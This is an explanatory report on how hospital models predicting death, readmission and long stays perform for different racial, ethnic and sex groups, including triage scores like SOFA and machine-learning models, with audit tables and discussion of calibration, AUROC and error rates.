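# Racial, ethnic and sex differences in the performance of hospital models that predict death, readmission and long stays

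## What do hospital risk models predict, and how are groups compared?

Hospital risk models estimate an inpatient's chance of outcomes such as death before discharge, an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and an unusually long stay. Some are point scores that a nurse can add up on paper, while others are machine-learning programs that compute a probability from thousands of entries in an electronic health record. Most American hospitals now run some kind of predictive model inside their record systems.

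A hospital that acts on these estimates needs to know whether they are as good for Black patients as for White patients, and for women as for men. Researchers audit a model by applying it to past patients, whose outcomes are known, and reporting its performance separately for each group. Most of these audits come from the United States. A gap between groups could be due to chance, a real difference in how ill the patients were, errors in the recorded data, or a poor choice of outcome for the model to predict. Distinguishing these explanations depends heavily on what the auditors measured, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still give one group probabilities that are much too high.

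### The outcomes and what hospitals do with the predictions

Death before discharge is the simplest outcome to define. It includes any death during the hospital stay, whether in intensive care or on an ordinary ward. A patient who dies the day after going home counts as a survivor. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) found that about 2% of adult inpatients at Stanford's hospitals died before discharge. Such deaths are several times more common in intensive care. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) found a rate of 8–9% in data from multiple hospitals.

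Predictions of death can guide triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough treatment for all of them. Sarkar and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines from New York and Michigan gave a score of 12 on the SOFA scale (described below) as a possible cut-off for admitting patients to intensive care or keeping them there. Hospitals and researchers also use the predictions for benchmarking, which means comparing units after allowing for how ill their patients were. The analyst adds up the predicted probabilities for all of a unit's patients to get the expected number of deaths, then compares it with the actual number. A unit with 80 deaths when 100 were expected appears to be doing well, but that conclusion depends on the probabilities being right for the kind of patients it treats.

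Readmission models predict whether a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Most definitions count only unplanned readmissions. The official US measure, set out in the National Quality Forum's *All Cause Admissions and Readmissions Fall Cycle 2021 SpecsTable*, counts readmissions for any cause except a specified set of planned ones. The details vary between audits. Pfohl and colleagues counted any further admission within 30 days. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), which studied 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida, counted only unplanned readmissions and excluded patients who had died in hospital or discharged themselves against medical advice. Under any of these definitions, a readmission records care used, which is not the same as care needed, as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive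 models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) points out.

Hospitals use readmission scores to decide who gets extra support at discharge. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a 2025 review, mentions a follow-up appointment within a week, home visits by a nurse, telephone calls about symptoms and remote monitoring. Hospitals also have a financial incentive to prevent readmissions, because Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers Americans aged 65 and over, has cut payments to hospitals with excess readmissions since 2012. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, will also count readmissions after sepsis towards the cuts from the 2030 programme year, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

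Researchers choose how many days count as a prolonged stay. Pfohl and colleagues used seven days or more for ordinary admissions and two cutoffs for intensive care, more than three days and more than seven. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since ordinary patients who leave on the sixth and seventh days, for example, get opposite labels. Predicting long stays can help a hospital plan its beds. *A study on the efficacy of APACHE-IV for predicting mortality*, which also tested predictions of length of stay, gives efficient use of intensive-care beds as a reason for predicting outcomes.

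The outcomes differ a good deal in frequency, and the frequencies differ between groups. These are the rates that Pfohl and colleagues report for 198,644 adults at Stanford, with one admission each:

| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Stayed 7 days or more | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 112,713 | 1.6% | 16.6% | 4.5% |
| Men | 85,923 | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| Asian | 29,460 | 2.1% | 17.1% | 5.4% |
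| Black | 7,813 | 2.0% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 1.8% | 19.3% | 5.4% |
| White | 107,359 | 2.0% | 20.2% | 4.9% |
| Other | 20,270 | 3.3% | 22.6% | 4.4% |

Black patients died about as often as White patients but more often stayed a week or longer. The rate at which an outcome occurs in a group, called its base rate, affects several of the usual measures of performance. These measures can also vary widely by chance when they are based on few outcomes. At a death rate of 2.0%, about 155 of the 7,813 Black patients died, and the random tenth of patients that the researchers held back for testing would include about 15 of those deaths.

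### Scores, tools and machine-learning models

The most elaborate intensive-care score is APACHE IVa, a version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. It uses 142 variables, including the worst physiological values from the first 24 hours in intensive care, age, chronic illnesses and the diagnosis on admission. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then gives the chance of death. Its developers used data from 104 units in 45 US hospitals. According to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, it gives no predictions for patients with burns, certain transplant patients or people who stayed less than four hours. The Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score (OASIS) also estimates the risk of death, but uses only ten variables from the first day. Its developers used data from 81,087 admissions to 86 US units.

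Experts designed the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to describe organ failure, and clinicians later began using it to predict outcomes. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, nervous system, kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It does not account for age or chronic illness. Because a SOFA total is not a probability, auditors cannot check directly whether it overstates the risk of death, so they compare death rates among patients with similar totals. The 2021 audit by Sarkar and colleagues examined this version of SOFA. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025 and ranked patients slightly better in its original report, with an AUROC (defined below) of 0.79 against 0.77, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and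 SOFA-2*.

LACE, a readmission tool, is named after its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death* to help clinicians find patients who might benefit from more intensive care after discharge. It predicts death or unplanned readmission, whichever comes first, and the usual threshold for high risk is 10 points. The HOSPITAL score has seven items, including haemoglobin and sodium levels at discharge, discharge from a cancer service and the number of admissions in the past year. Wang and colleagues tested a version without haemoglobin and sodium because state discharge databases hold no laboratory values.

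The CMS readmission measure is meant to compare hospitals, but Wang and colleagues used its patient-level part, which includes age and more than 100 variables for medical conditions, to score individuals. CMS has since changed the measure. The current hybrid version, described in CMS's *Core Clinical Data Elements for the Hybrid Hospital-Wide Readmission Measure*, combines insurance claims with the first vital signs and laboratory results from the hospital's own records, for Medicare patients aged 65 and over.

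Machine-learning models use many variables instead of a short list. Pfohl and colleagues turned each Stanford patient's medical history into yes-or-no entries that recorded whether a given diagnosis, drug order, procedure, laboratory result or phrase in a clinical note had appeared in a given period, such as the four hours before admission, the month before, or any earlier time. This produced 539,823 features, including race, ethnicity and sex. Software then adjusted the weights of a neural network until its predicted probabilities fitted the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The recorded outcome is called the label, and the researchers later test the model against it too.

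Three databases recur in this report. MIMIC-III holds intensive-care admissions to one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, from 2001 to 2012. The eICU database covers more than 200,000 patient stays in 335 units at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all in a programme that gives intensive-care teams remote support. STARR is Stanford's data warehouse, with about three million patients seen between 1990 and 2020. Much of this data is old, and a score that fitted patients in 2005 may not fit patients today.

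### Measures of performance

Discrimination is used here as a statistical term, unrelated to unfair treatment, for how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts death, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

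The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every probability by 100 makes even a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but it doesn't change the AUROC.

Audits usually compute the AUROC within each group, comparing Black patients who died with Black patients who survived, and doing the same for other groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing these figures can mislead. A hospital with limited support places ranks all its patients on one list, but the within-group figures don't measure how often a Black patient who will be readmitted ranks above a White patient who will not.

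Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. At its simplest it is a matter of averages. For deaths, the usual summary is the standardised mortality ratio:

SMR = observed deaths ÷ the sum of the predicted probabilities of death

A standardized mortality ratio (SMR) below 1 means the model predicted more deaths than occurred, and a ratio above 1 means it predicted too few. Benchmarking uses the same ratio, which makes it hard to interpret. If one group of patients has an SMR of 0.8, the ratio alone cannot show whether the model overstated their risk or they received better care than the patients whose data the developers used.

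An average can also be right while the individual probabilities are wrong. A model might give frail patients a 60% risk when 40% die and robust patients a 1% risk when 5% die. With five robust patients for every frail one, its SMR would still be 1. The calibration slope, which can detect this problem, is the coefficient from a regression of the outcome on the model's predictions (on a log-odds scale). Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as in this example, where high risks are too high and low risks are too low. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of observed against predicted risk across the whole range, and mention separate plots for subgroups as a way to assess fairness. Separate plots are useful because a model that overstates risk in one group and understates it in another can look well calibrated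 when an analyst pools the two.

The false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) depend on a cut-off, the score at or above which the hospital treats a patient as high risk. The FNR is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model labelled low risk. The FPR is the share of patients without the outcome whom it labelled high risk. In a readmission programme, a false negative is a patient who was offered no support and was readmitted, and a false positive is one who got support and had no recorded readmission. In triage, a false positive can harm the patient. If a high predicted risk of death counts against giving a patient a ventilator, someone wrongly labelled high risk may be denied one and die. A higher FPR in one group could therefore mean extra help or denied treatment, depending on how the hospital uses the score.

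How the cut-off is chosen also matters. Wang and colleagues kept the existing cut-offs for LACE and HOSPITAL, with an adjustment for the missing HOSPITAL items. For the CMS formula, they chose the cut-off that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object to that method in general because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. They would base the cut-off on the clinical decision. For example, a cut-off of 10% makes sense if clinicians will accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

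The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The score combines discrimination and calibration, and it also depends on the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for every patient scores 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. A group with a lower death rate will therefore tend to have a better Brier score even when the model works equally well for both groups.

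The Brier score only partly measures calibration, but some audits treat it as a calibration measure. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it to report better calibration for White than for Black patients. When a Brier score is computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, it equals the share of patients the model got wrong. The Brier scores in that audit equal the misclassification rates for both races, for every model, in both states. They are almost certainly misclassification rates, and they are not evidence about calibration.

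A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The ovarian model ranked patients very well when Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk has an SMR of 1 but an AUROC of 0.5.

### How race, ethnicity and sex get into the record

All of these comparisons require someone to assign each patient to a group. According to Sarkar and colleagues, an administrator typically asks the patient or a relative which ethnicity the patient identifies with, or copies the entry from earlier records, and both methods introduce some errors. When they wrote in 2021, US federal guidance had five categories of race and a separate question on whether a person was Hispanic or Latino.

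Researchers then combine or drop some of the recorded categories. Pfohl and colleagues classed patients as Hispanic if their ethnicity was recorded as Hispanic, and otherwise used their recorded race. They merged groups with too few outcomes into "Other". In the Stanford data, these were Native American and Pacific Islander patients. In MIMIC-III, the merging left only "White" and "Other". Sarkar and colleagues kept Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients. They dropped Native American patients (946 in the eICU data and 57 in MIMIC-III) and anyone whose ethnicity was missing or unspecific.

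Sex looks simpler than race and ethnicity in the data, though this may be misleading. The common data format that Pfohl and colleagues used has a "gender" field, which is defined in terms of biological sex and almost always contains male or female. Eight of the 198,644 Stanford patients had another entry, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison by sex.

### A correct score applied to two groups

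Suppose a readmission score takes two values, 10% and 30%, and is perfectly calibrated in both of a hospital's patient groups. In each group, the hospital readmits one in ten patients who score 10% and three in ten who score 30%. It offers support to everyone who scores above 20%.

Group A has 800 patients with a risk score of 10% and 200 with a score of 30%. Eighty of the low scorers and 60 of the high scorers return to hospital, 140 in all. The 80 low scorers who return get no support, so the false negative rate (FNR) is 80/140, or 57%. Of the 860 patients who do not return, 140 scored 30%, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 140/860, or 16%.

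Group B has 500 patients at each value, and 50 low scorers and 150 high scorers return. The FNR is 50/200, or 25%, and the FPR is 350/800, or 44%. For a score with two values, the AUROC is 1 minus the average of the FNR and FPR, so it is about 0.63 in group A and 0.66 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% / at 30% | 800 / 200 | 500 / 500 |
| Base rate | 14% | 20% |
| Observed ÷ predicted readmissions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
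| FNR | 57% | 25% |
| FPR | 16% | 44% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Brier score | 0.114 | 0.150 |

An auditor who looked only at the FNR would report that the model fails group A, where it misses more than half of the patients who come back. The FPR would suggest a problem in group B. By the Brier score the model is more accurate in group A, and by the AUROC it is better in group B. Yet every probability is right in both groups. Error rates and AUROC depend on who is in the group as well as on the model, so a gap in either is not, taken alone, evidence that the model has misjudged anyone's risk. (The gap can still matter to patients. In group A, 80 people came back to hospital without having had any support, and the correctness of their 10% is little comfort.)

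A group's AUROC depends on how much risk varies among its patients, as well as on the base rate. If the score can take a third value, 20%, there could be a group C of 1,000 patients who all have a true risk of 20% and receive that score. As many of them return as in group B, and calibration is again perfect, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because every patient has the same score. The effect is milder in real patients, but a group whose members are similar in age and illness still tends to have a lower AUROC than a mixed group, even when the same model gives correct probabilities for both.

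## Do intensive-care severity scores predict death equally well for all racial groups?

In most audits, severity scores rank intensive-care patients by risk of death about equally well whatever their race. But the scores tend to overstate that risk for everyone, and more so for Black patients than for White patients. The broadest evidence comes from a 2021 audit by Sarkar and colleagues, which examined death before discharge across 166,751 admissions in the eICU and MIMIC-III databases (the published group totals add up to nine fewer).

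### APACHE IVa and OASIS

APACHE IVa ranked patients by risk of death well in every group. In the eICU data, its AUROC was 0.89 for Hispanic patients, 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for both Asian and White patients. These differences were statistically significant (p = 0.016), but even small differences can reach significance with 122,919 admissions, and they don't suggest that the score works best for White patients. OASIS, tested on MIMIC-III, ranked patients less well but just as evenly across groups. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 for Black patients to 0.77 for Asian patients, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.85).

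The predicted numbers of deaths were further apart. Sarkar and colleagues gave the counts in the preprint of their paper:

| Score and group | Admissions | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa (eICU): Black | 15,299 | 1,813 | 1,219 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic | 5,057 | 608 | 442 | 0.73 |
| White | 100,694 | 11,456 | 8,732 | 0.76 |
| Asian | 1,869 | 220 | 169 | 0.77 |
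| OASIS (MIMIC-III): Black | 4,853 | 657 | 443 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic | 1,784 | 210 | 134 | 0.64 |
| White | 35,997 | 5,081 | 4,114 | 0.81 |
| Asian | 1,189 | 165 | 156 | 0.95 |

APACHE IVa predicted that about 12% of Black patients in eICU would die, and about 8% did. For White patients, it predicted 11.4%, and 8.7% died.

Most of that error is common to all four groups. Across them, APACHE IVa predicted 14,097 deaths and 10,562 occurred, a ratio of 0.75. If a hospital multiplied every patient's predicted probability by 0.75, predicted deaths would be within about 3% of actual deaths for White and Hispanic patients, but Black patients would still die about 10% less often than predicted. At an average risk of 9%, that is a gap of roughly one percentage point. The same correction for OASIS would leave about 15% fewer deaths than predicted among Black patients.

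The difference between Black and White patients is very unlikely to be due to chance in either database (p < 0.0001 in both). The evidence for other differences is weaker. Hispanic patients had a clearly lower SMR than White patients under OASIS, but in eICU the confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped. The SMR of 0.95 for Asian patients is based on 156 deaths, with a rough 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.1.

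Case mix may also contribute. In every group the SMR was nearer to 1 among patients at high predicted risk, so a group with many low-risk patients would have a lower overall SMR even if the score were equally accurate across groups at each level of risk. This could account for some of the Hispanic result under OASIS, since average predicted risk was 11.8% for Hispanic patients and 14.1% for White patients. It is a poor explanation for the result among Black patients in eICU, whose average predicted risk was slightly higher than that of White patients.

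In benchmarking, as Sarkar and colleagues point out, such an error would flatter a unit that treats mostly Black patients.

### SOFA and the rationing of ventilators

Overstated risk matters more when a hospital uses the score to decide whom to treat. American states and hospitals have crisis standards of care, which are plans for emergencies with too few ventilators or intensive-care beds. Most give priority to the patients most likely to survive. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* reports that a survey in August 2020 found 26 triage policies for COVID-19, 20 of which used some form of SOFA. Under New York's plan, patients with a score below 8 have the highest priority and those with 12 or more the lowest. Guidelines from New York and Michigan also call for a review of whether to continue treatment if a patient's score is still between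 8 and 11 after 48 or 120 hours. If a score of 8 goes with a lower risk of death in Black patients than in White patients, a Black patient can lose a ventilator to a White patient who is no more likely to survive.

Hospitals rarely, if ever, reached that point. In 2021 one of the researchers wrote in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* that no hospital had yet had to use its plan. None of the 22 midwestern hospitals in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) activated a plan between March 2020 and March 2022. The estimates of who would have lost priority therefore come from applying the rules to past patients.

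For SOFA, Sarkar and colleagues compared death rates within the three score bands of the New York plan:

| SOFA score | Database | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | eICU | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 0–7 | MIMIC-III | 5.6% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| 8–11 | eICU | 26.4% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 8–11 | MIMIC-III | 24.4% | 18.2% | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| 12 or more | eICU | 49.5% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
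| 12 or more | MIMIC-III | 56.8% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 54.1% |

Sarkar and colleagues' data cannot support their conclusion that SOFA, like the other two scores, overpredicted death in all groups, because SOFA scores were not predictions that could be compared with the outcome. The table shows that Black patients died less often than White patients in every score band. The evidence for this is strong for scores of 0 to 7 and much weaker for higher scores. The differences in the two upper bands in eICU could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65 and 0.20), as could the difference in the top band in MIMIC-III (p = 0.92). Patients with scores of 0 to 7 would have had top priority under the New York plan anyway, so these figures alone do not establish that anyone would have lost a place.

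In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, a 2021 study of triage, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues compared SOFA with the second version of the Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score (LAPS2). They used records of 113,158 Black and White patients, 27,644 of them Black, admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. LAPS2 ranked patients by risk of death better than SOFA did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.68, and its probabilities were more accurate. But both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients.

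Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score across Patients* that SOFA ranked patients' risk of death more accurately among Black patients (AUROC 0.72) than among White patients (0.67). The AUROCs alone would not have revealed the error that could deprive Black patients of treatment.

Ashana and colleagues then simulated triage under a popular plan, using observed deaths to determine each patient's correct priority group. The plan wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the highest priority group. Of the Black patients it placed in lower groups, 81.6% belonged in the highest. The Penn LDI article calls the simulation "rudimentary", so the figures are best taken as rough estimates.

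Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, used the same eICU database as the audit by Sarkar and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. They analysed 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals, 16,688 of them by Black patients and the rest by White patients. They calculated SOFA from the worst values in the day before and the day after admission to intensive care, when a triage officer would need the score. They also compared patients within the same hospital, because a hospital would ration care among its own patients.

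SOFA scores had almost the same distribution in the two groups, with a median of 4 in both. Black patients were nevertheless more likely to survive at low scores. The researchers applied the cut-offs from three state plans:

| Plan | Scores with top priority | Deaths in top tier, White | Deaths in top tier, Black | Black patients' stays wrongly excluded in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
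| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2,601 (15.6%) |
| New York | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 1,086 (6.5%) |

Within a given hospital, the odds of death in the top tier were 27% to 35% lower for Black patients than for White patients, depending on the plan. (The paper's summary reports only 2% lower odds at equal scores, but that figure comes from an interaction term in a regression on the whole range of scores and is a poor estimate of the gap within a tier.) The odds were also lower for Black patients in the bottom tier of each plan. For scores between those tiers, the pattern was less consistent. Among patients with scores of 9 to 11, for example, 26.2% of Black patients and 23.8% of White patients died, before any adjustment for hospital.

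The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the cut-off for Black patients until the Black and White patients who qualified for treatment had equal odds of death. Miller and colleagues found that a two-point increase was enough. Under the Pennsylvania plan, this would have allowed treatment in 2,601 more of the Black patients' stays in a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets treatment. In a mild shortage, when only the bottom tier goes without, it would have allowed treatment in 379 more, or 2.3% of Black patients' stays. Those 379 were 57% of the stays in which the original cut-off would have denied a Black patient treatment.

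The figure of 15.6% probably overstates the harm. The 2,601 stays are all those in which a Black patient had a score of 6 or 7, and by the published counts 9.4% of them ended in death. Among White patients with the same scores, 11.1% died, so SOFA did overstate the Black patients' risk by comparison. But the Black patients' death rate was far above the 3.8% average for White patients in the top tier. The higher cut-off makes the average death rates equal by adding fairly high-risk Black patients to a tier in which the other Black patients are at unusually low risk. The 2,601 were therefore not necessarily each as likely to survive as the White patients who would have been treated instead.

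The Pennsylvania and Maryland plans also lower the priority of patients with serious chronic illness. Like SOFA, the Pennsylvania version of this rule affected Black patients more, lowering priority in 9.6% of their stays compared with 6.8% of White patients' stays.

### Patients with COVID-19

The patients in these three studies did not have COVID-19, the disease that had prompted the interest in triage. Gershengorn and colleagues examined 20,045 admissions to the University of Miami's hospitals in 2020 and 2021, including 1,894 patients with the infection. Among the infected patients, SOFA was well calibrated in every racial and ethnic group, although the small number of Black patients left considerable uncertainty. Among patients without COVID-19, it was poorly calibrated, understating low risks and overstating moderate ones in much the same way for Black and White patients. This conflicts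 with the result from Ashana and colleagues. The two studies differed in how patients were selected and when they were scored, but the Miami researchers were not sure that these differences were enough to explain the disagreement.

Miami's intensive-care patients are also an exception to the general finding that SOFA ranks patients by risk about equally well in every group. The AUROC was 0.817 for non-Hispanic White patients and 0.746 for Hispanic White patients. Among 629 patients on ventilators, it was 0.871 for non-Hispanic White patients and 0.719 for non-Hispanic Black patients. These were secondary analyses in small groups and were not corrected for multiple comparisons. In the eICU data, by contrast, SOFA performed better for Black patients. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024) reports AUROCs there of 0.808 for Black patients and 0.726 for White patients.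 It found no significant difference between the two groups among patients with COVID-19.

Other researchers asked whether Black patients with COVID-19 had higher SOFA scores. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, studied 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system and found that Black patients, though not Hispanic patients, were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, another study of COVID-19 patients, also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths or intensive-care admissions. The finding on deaths matters because higher scores could mean that Black patients arrived more seriously ill, in which case one would expect more of them to die.

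In Boston, *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and O'Donoghue, 2022) tested a triage score that combined SOFA with chronic illness. The study covered 498 intensive-care patients at six hospitals in the spring of 2020. Fewer than half of the patients had COVID-19. The score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients, according to CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority*. Only about 79 of the patients were Black, so 15.2% is about 12 people.

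### Possible explanations

Sarkar and colleagues discussed several reasons why the scores might overstate Black patients' risk, but did not test them. Researchers have since tested some of them, mostly for SOFA.

APACHE IV was published in 2006 and OASIS in 2013, so if intensive care has improved since, both scores will now predict too many deaths. That could explain why the SMRs were below 1 for everyone, but, as Sarkar and colleagues note, it should have affected all groups equally. They also point out that about 70% of the patients in both development datasets were White. None of these studies tested whether refitting APACHE IVa or OASIS to recent patients would close the gap. Hermsen and colleagues did fit a new formula for converting SOFA into a probability of death in intensive care or transfer to a hospice, using patients on life support in 2020–2022, 90% of whom had tested positive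 for COVID-19. In the same Chicago-area patients used to derive it, the formula predicted that 23.6% of Black patients' episodes of life support would end this way, but only 20.5% did, an error that old data cannot explain.

**Age.** Black patients in intensive care are younger on average, by almost eight years in the study by Miller and colleagues, and SOFA takes no account of age. The omission is serious. Hermsen and colleagues found that each decade of life raised the risk of death by as much as 2.6 SOFA points. In their St Louis hospitals, SOFA implied a risk of 13% for patients under 40, of whom 5% died, and 14% for those over 80, of whom 31% died. They then added age to the formula:

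| Group and hospitals | Observed deaths | Predicted from SOFA | Predicted from SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Chicago area | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| White, Chicago area | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Black, St Louis area | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| White, St Louis area | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |

Adjusting for age removed a little under a third of the error for Black patients in the Chicago area and about an eighth of it around St Louis, but it removed more of the error for White patients. Miller and colleagues likewise found that the racial difference shrank but remained statistically significant after they adjusted for age, chronic illness and the diagnosis on admission. Age is an even weaker explanation for APACHE IVa and OASIS, which already include it.

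Severity scores count an abnormal laboratory result as a sign of acute illness, but some patients have abnormal results even when they are not acutely ill. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, is the best example. A patient with longstanding kidney disease may have a high level every day, which adds points to their SOFA score when they are admitted for something else. In the eICU data, 20.4% of Black patients' stays involved a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients' stays. Creatinine is also higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equally good kidney function.

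This explanation has the best support. When Miller and colleagues separated SOFA into its six parts, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients at equal kidney scores. There was no significant difference for the lungs, liver, heart or nervous system, and Black patients had higher odds of death at equal blood clotting scores. Ashana and colleagues found that removing creatinine from SOFA made its errors more similar in the two groups. Creatinine cannot be the whole explanation, though, because OASIS uses no laboratory results and had a wider gap between Black and White patients than APACHE IVa did. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that obesity might have a similar effect, since it too can make a patient's usual measurements appear abnormal, but they had no data to check this.

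**Differences in treatment.** Black patients would also die less often than predicted if they received better care. Sarkar and colleagues thought this unlikely, given other evidence about the care that minority patients receive. Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, so Black patients going to better hospitals can't explain their result. Black patients had no limits on treatment in 94.4% of stays, compared with 90.3% for White patients, which could lower Black patients' death rate in hospital even if they were just as ill. But the racial difference remained when the researchers excluded everyone with a limit on treatment. It also remained when they used only patients with arterial blood measurements, which avoid the known errors of pulse oximeters in people with darker skin. Miller and colleagues speculate that chronic hardship alters the body's response to illness,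 but say that their data cannot confirm it.

### SOFA-2

Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* that the developers of the revised score, SOFA-2, checked it on more than three million admissions in nine countries but did not report results for demographic groups. Ellen and colleagues tested it by race in 64,015 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database that covers 2008 to 2022. The outcome was death in intensive care or within six hours of leaving it. The AUROC was 0.79 for Black patients, 0.77 for White, 0.76 for Hispanic and 0.74 for Asian patients, and none of the differences from White patients was statistically significant.

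To check calibration, the researchers fitted one formula for the whole cohort that converted SOFA-2 scores into a probability of death. The odds of death were about 16% lower than predicted for White patients and 10% lower for Black patients, though the confidence interval for Black patients included zero error. Studies of the original SOFA usually find the reverse pattern, but the difference between the two groups here is small enough to be due to chance.

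The revision may not explain the different result. Ellen and colleagues did not run the original score on the same patients, so the difference could equally come from the hospital, the period or the outcome. SOFA-2 still uses creatinine, and *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (2026) confirmed, in nearly 30,000 admissions, that it ranks patients on the first day only slightly better than the original does. Performance also still varies greatly with age. The AUROC fell from 0.85 in patients under 45 to 0.72 in those aged 75 and over, and the formula overstated risk in the young and understated it in the old.

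The result by race is also uncertain because the hospital had no recorded race or ethnicity for 9,163 patients (14.3% of the total). Of these patients, 14.1% died, compared with 6.0% of both Black and White patients, and their odds of death were nearly twice what SOFA-2 predicted. Including them in the fit raised the predicted risk for everyone else, which is why the score appears to overpredict deaths among both Black and White patients. The group had 1,293 deaths, compared with 349 among patients recorded as Black. If even a modest share of the 1,293 were Black, the comparison with White patients could change in either direction. Sarkar and colleagues' results for the same hospital leave out such patients and may have the same weakness.

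## Do machine-learning models of hospital death do worse for Black patients?

Machine-learning models probably don't do worse at ranking Black patients by risk of death. In the larger audits, their rankings are about as accurate for Black patients as for White patients, and in some cases more accurate. The main exception is a 2022 study of a well-known research model, but the study's results for Black patients are based on a few dozen deaths. Gaps in calibration and in error rates at a cut-off are more common than gaps in ranking.

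### A research model tested in Boston and at Stanford

The model in the 2022 study is a neural network that uses 17 measurements from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, such as heart rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to estimate the chance of death before discharge. Harutyunyan and colleagues had published it as a benchmark, a standard task on which researchers compare their methods. Several dozen other teams then used it without reporting any check of its performance by race.

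Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, made that check in three stages. They first tested the model on held-out patients from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that supplied its training data, and then on 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford between 2014 and 2019. Finally, they retrained it on part of the Stanford data and tested it on the rest.

| Stage | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, all patients | Deaths among Black patients in the test (estimated) |
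|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boston | Boston | 0.86 | 30 |
| 2 | Boston | Stanford | 0.83 | 33 |
| 3 | Stanford | Stanford | 0.87 | 4 |

At every stage, the model ranked Black patients by risk of death less accurately than it ranked White patients. Röösli and colleagues argue that death rates do not explain this. They expected outcomes to be harder to predict in groups with higher death rates, but White patients had the higher rate in the Boston test (11.3% against 9.7%). At Stanford the rates were close, at 8.7% for White and 9.3% for Black patients. After retraining, Black patients had the lowest death rate of any group in the test data (7.3%), but the model ranked them by far the least accurately.

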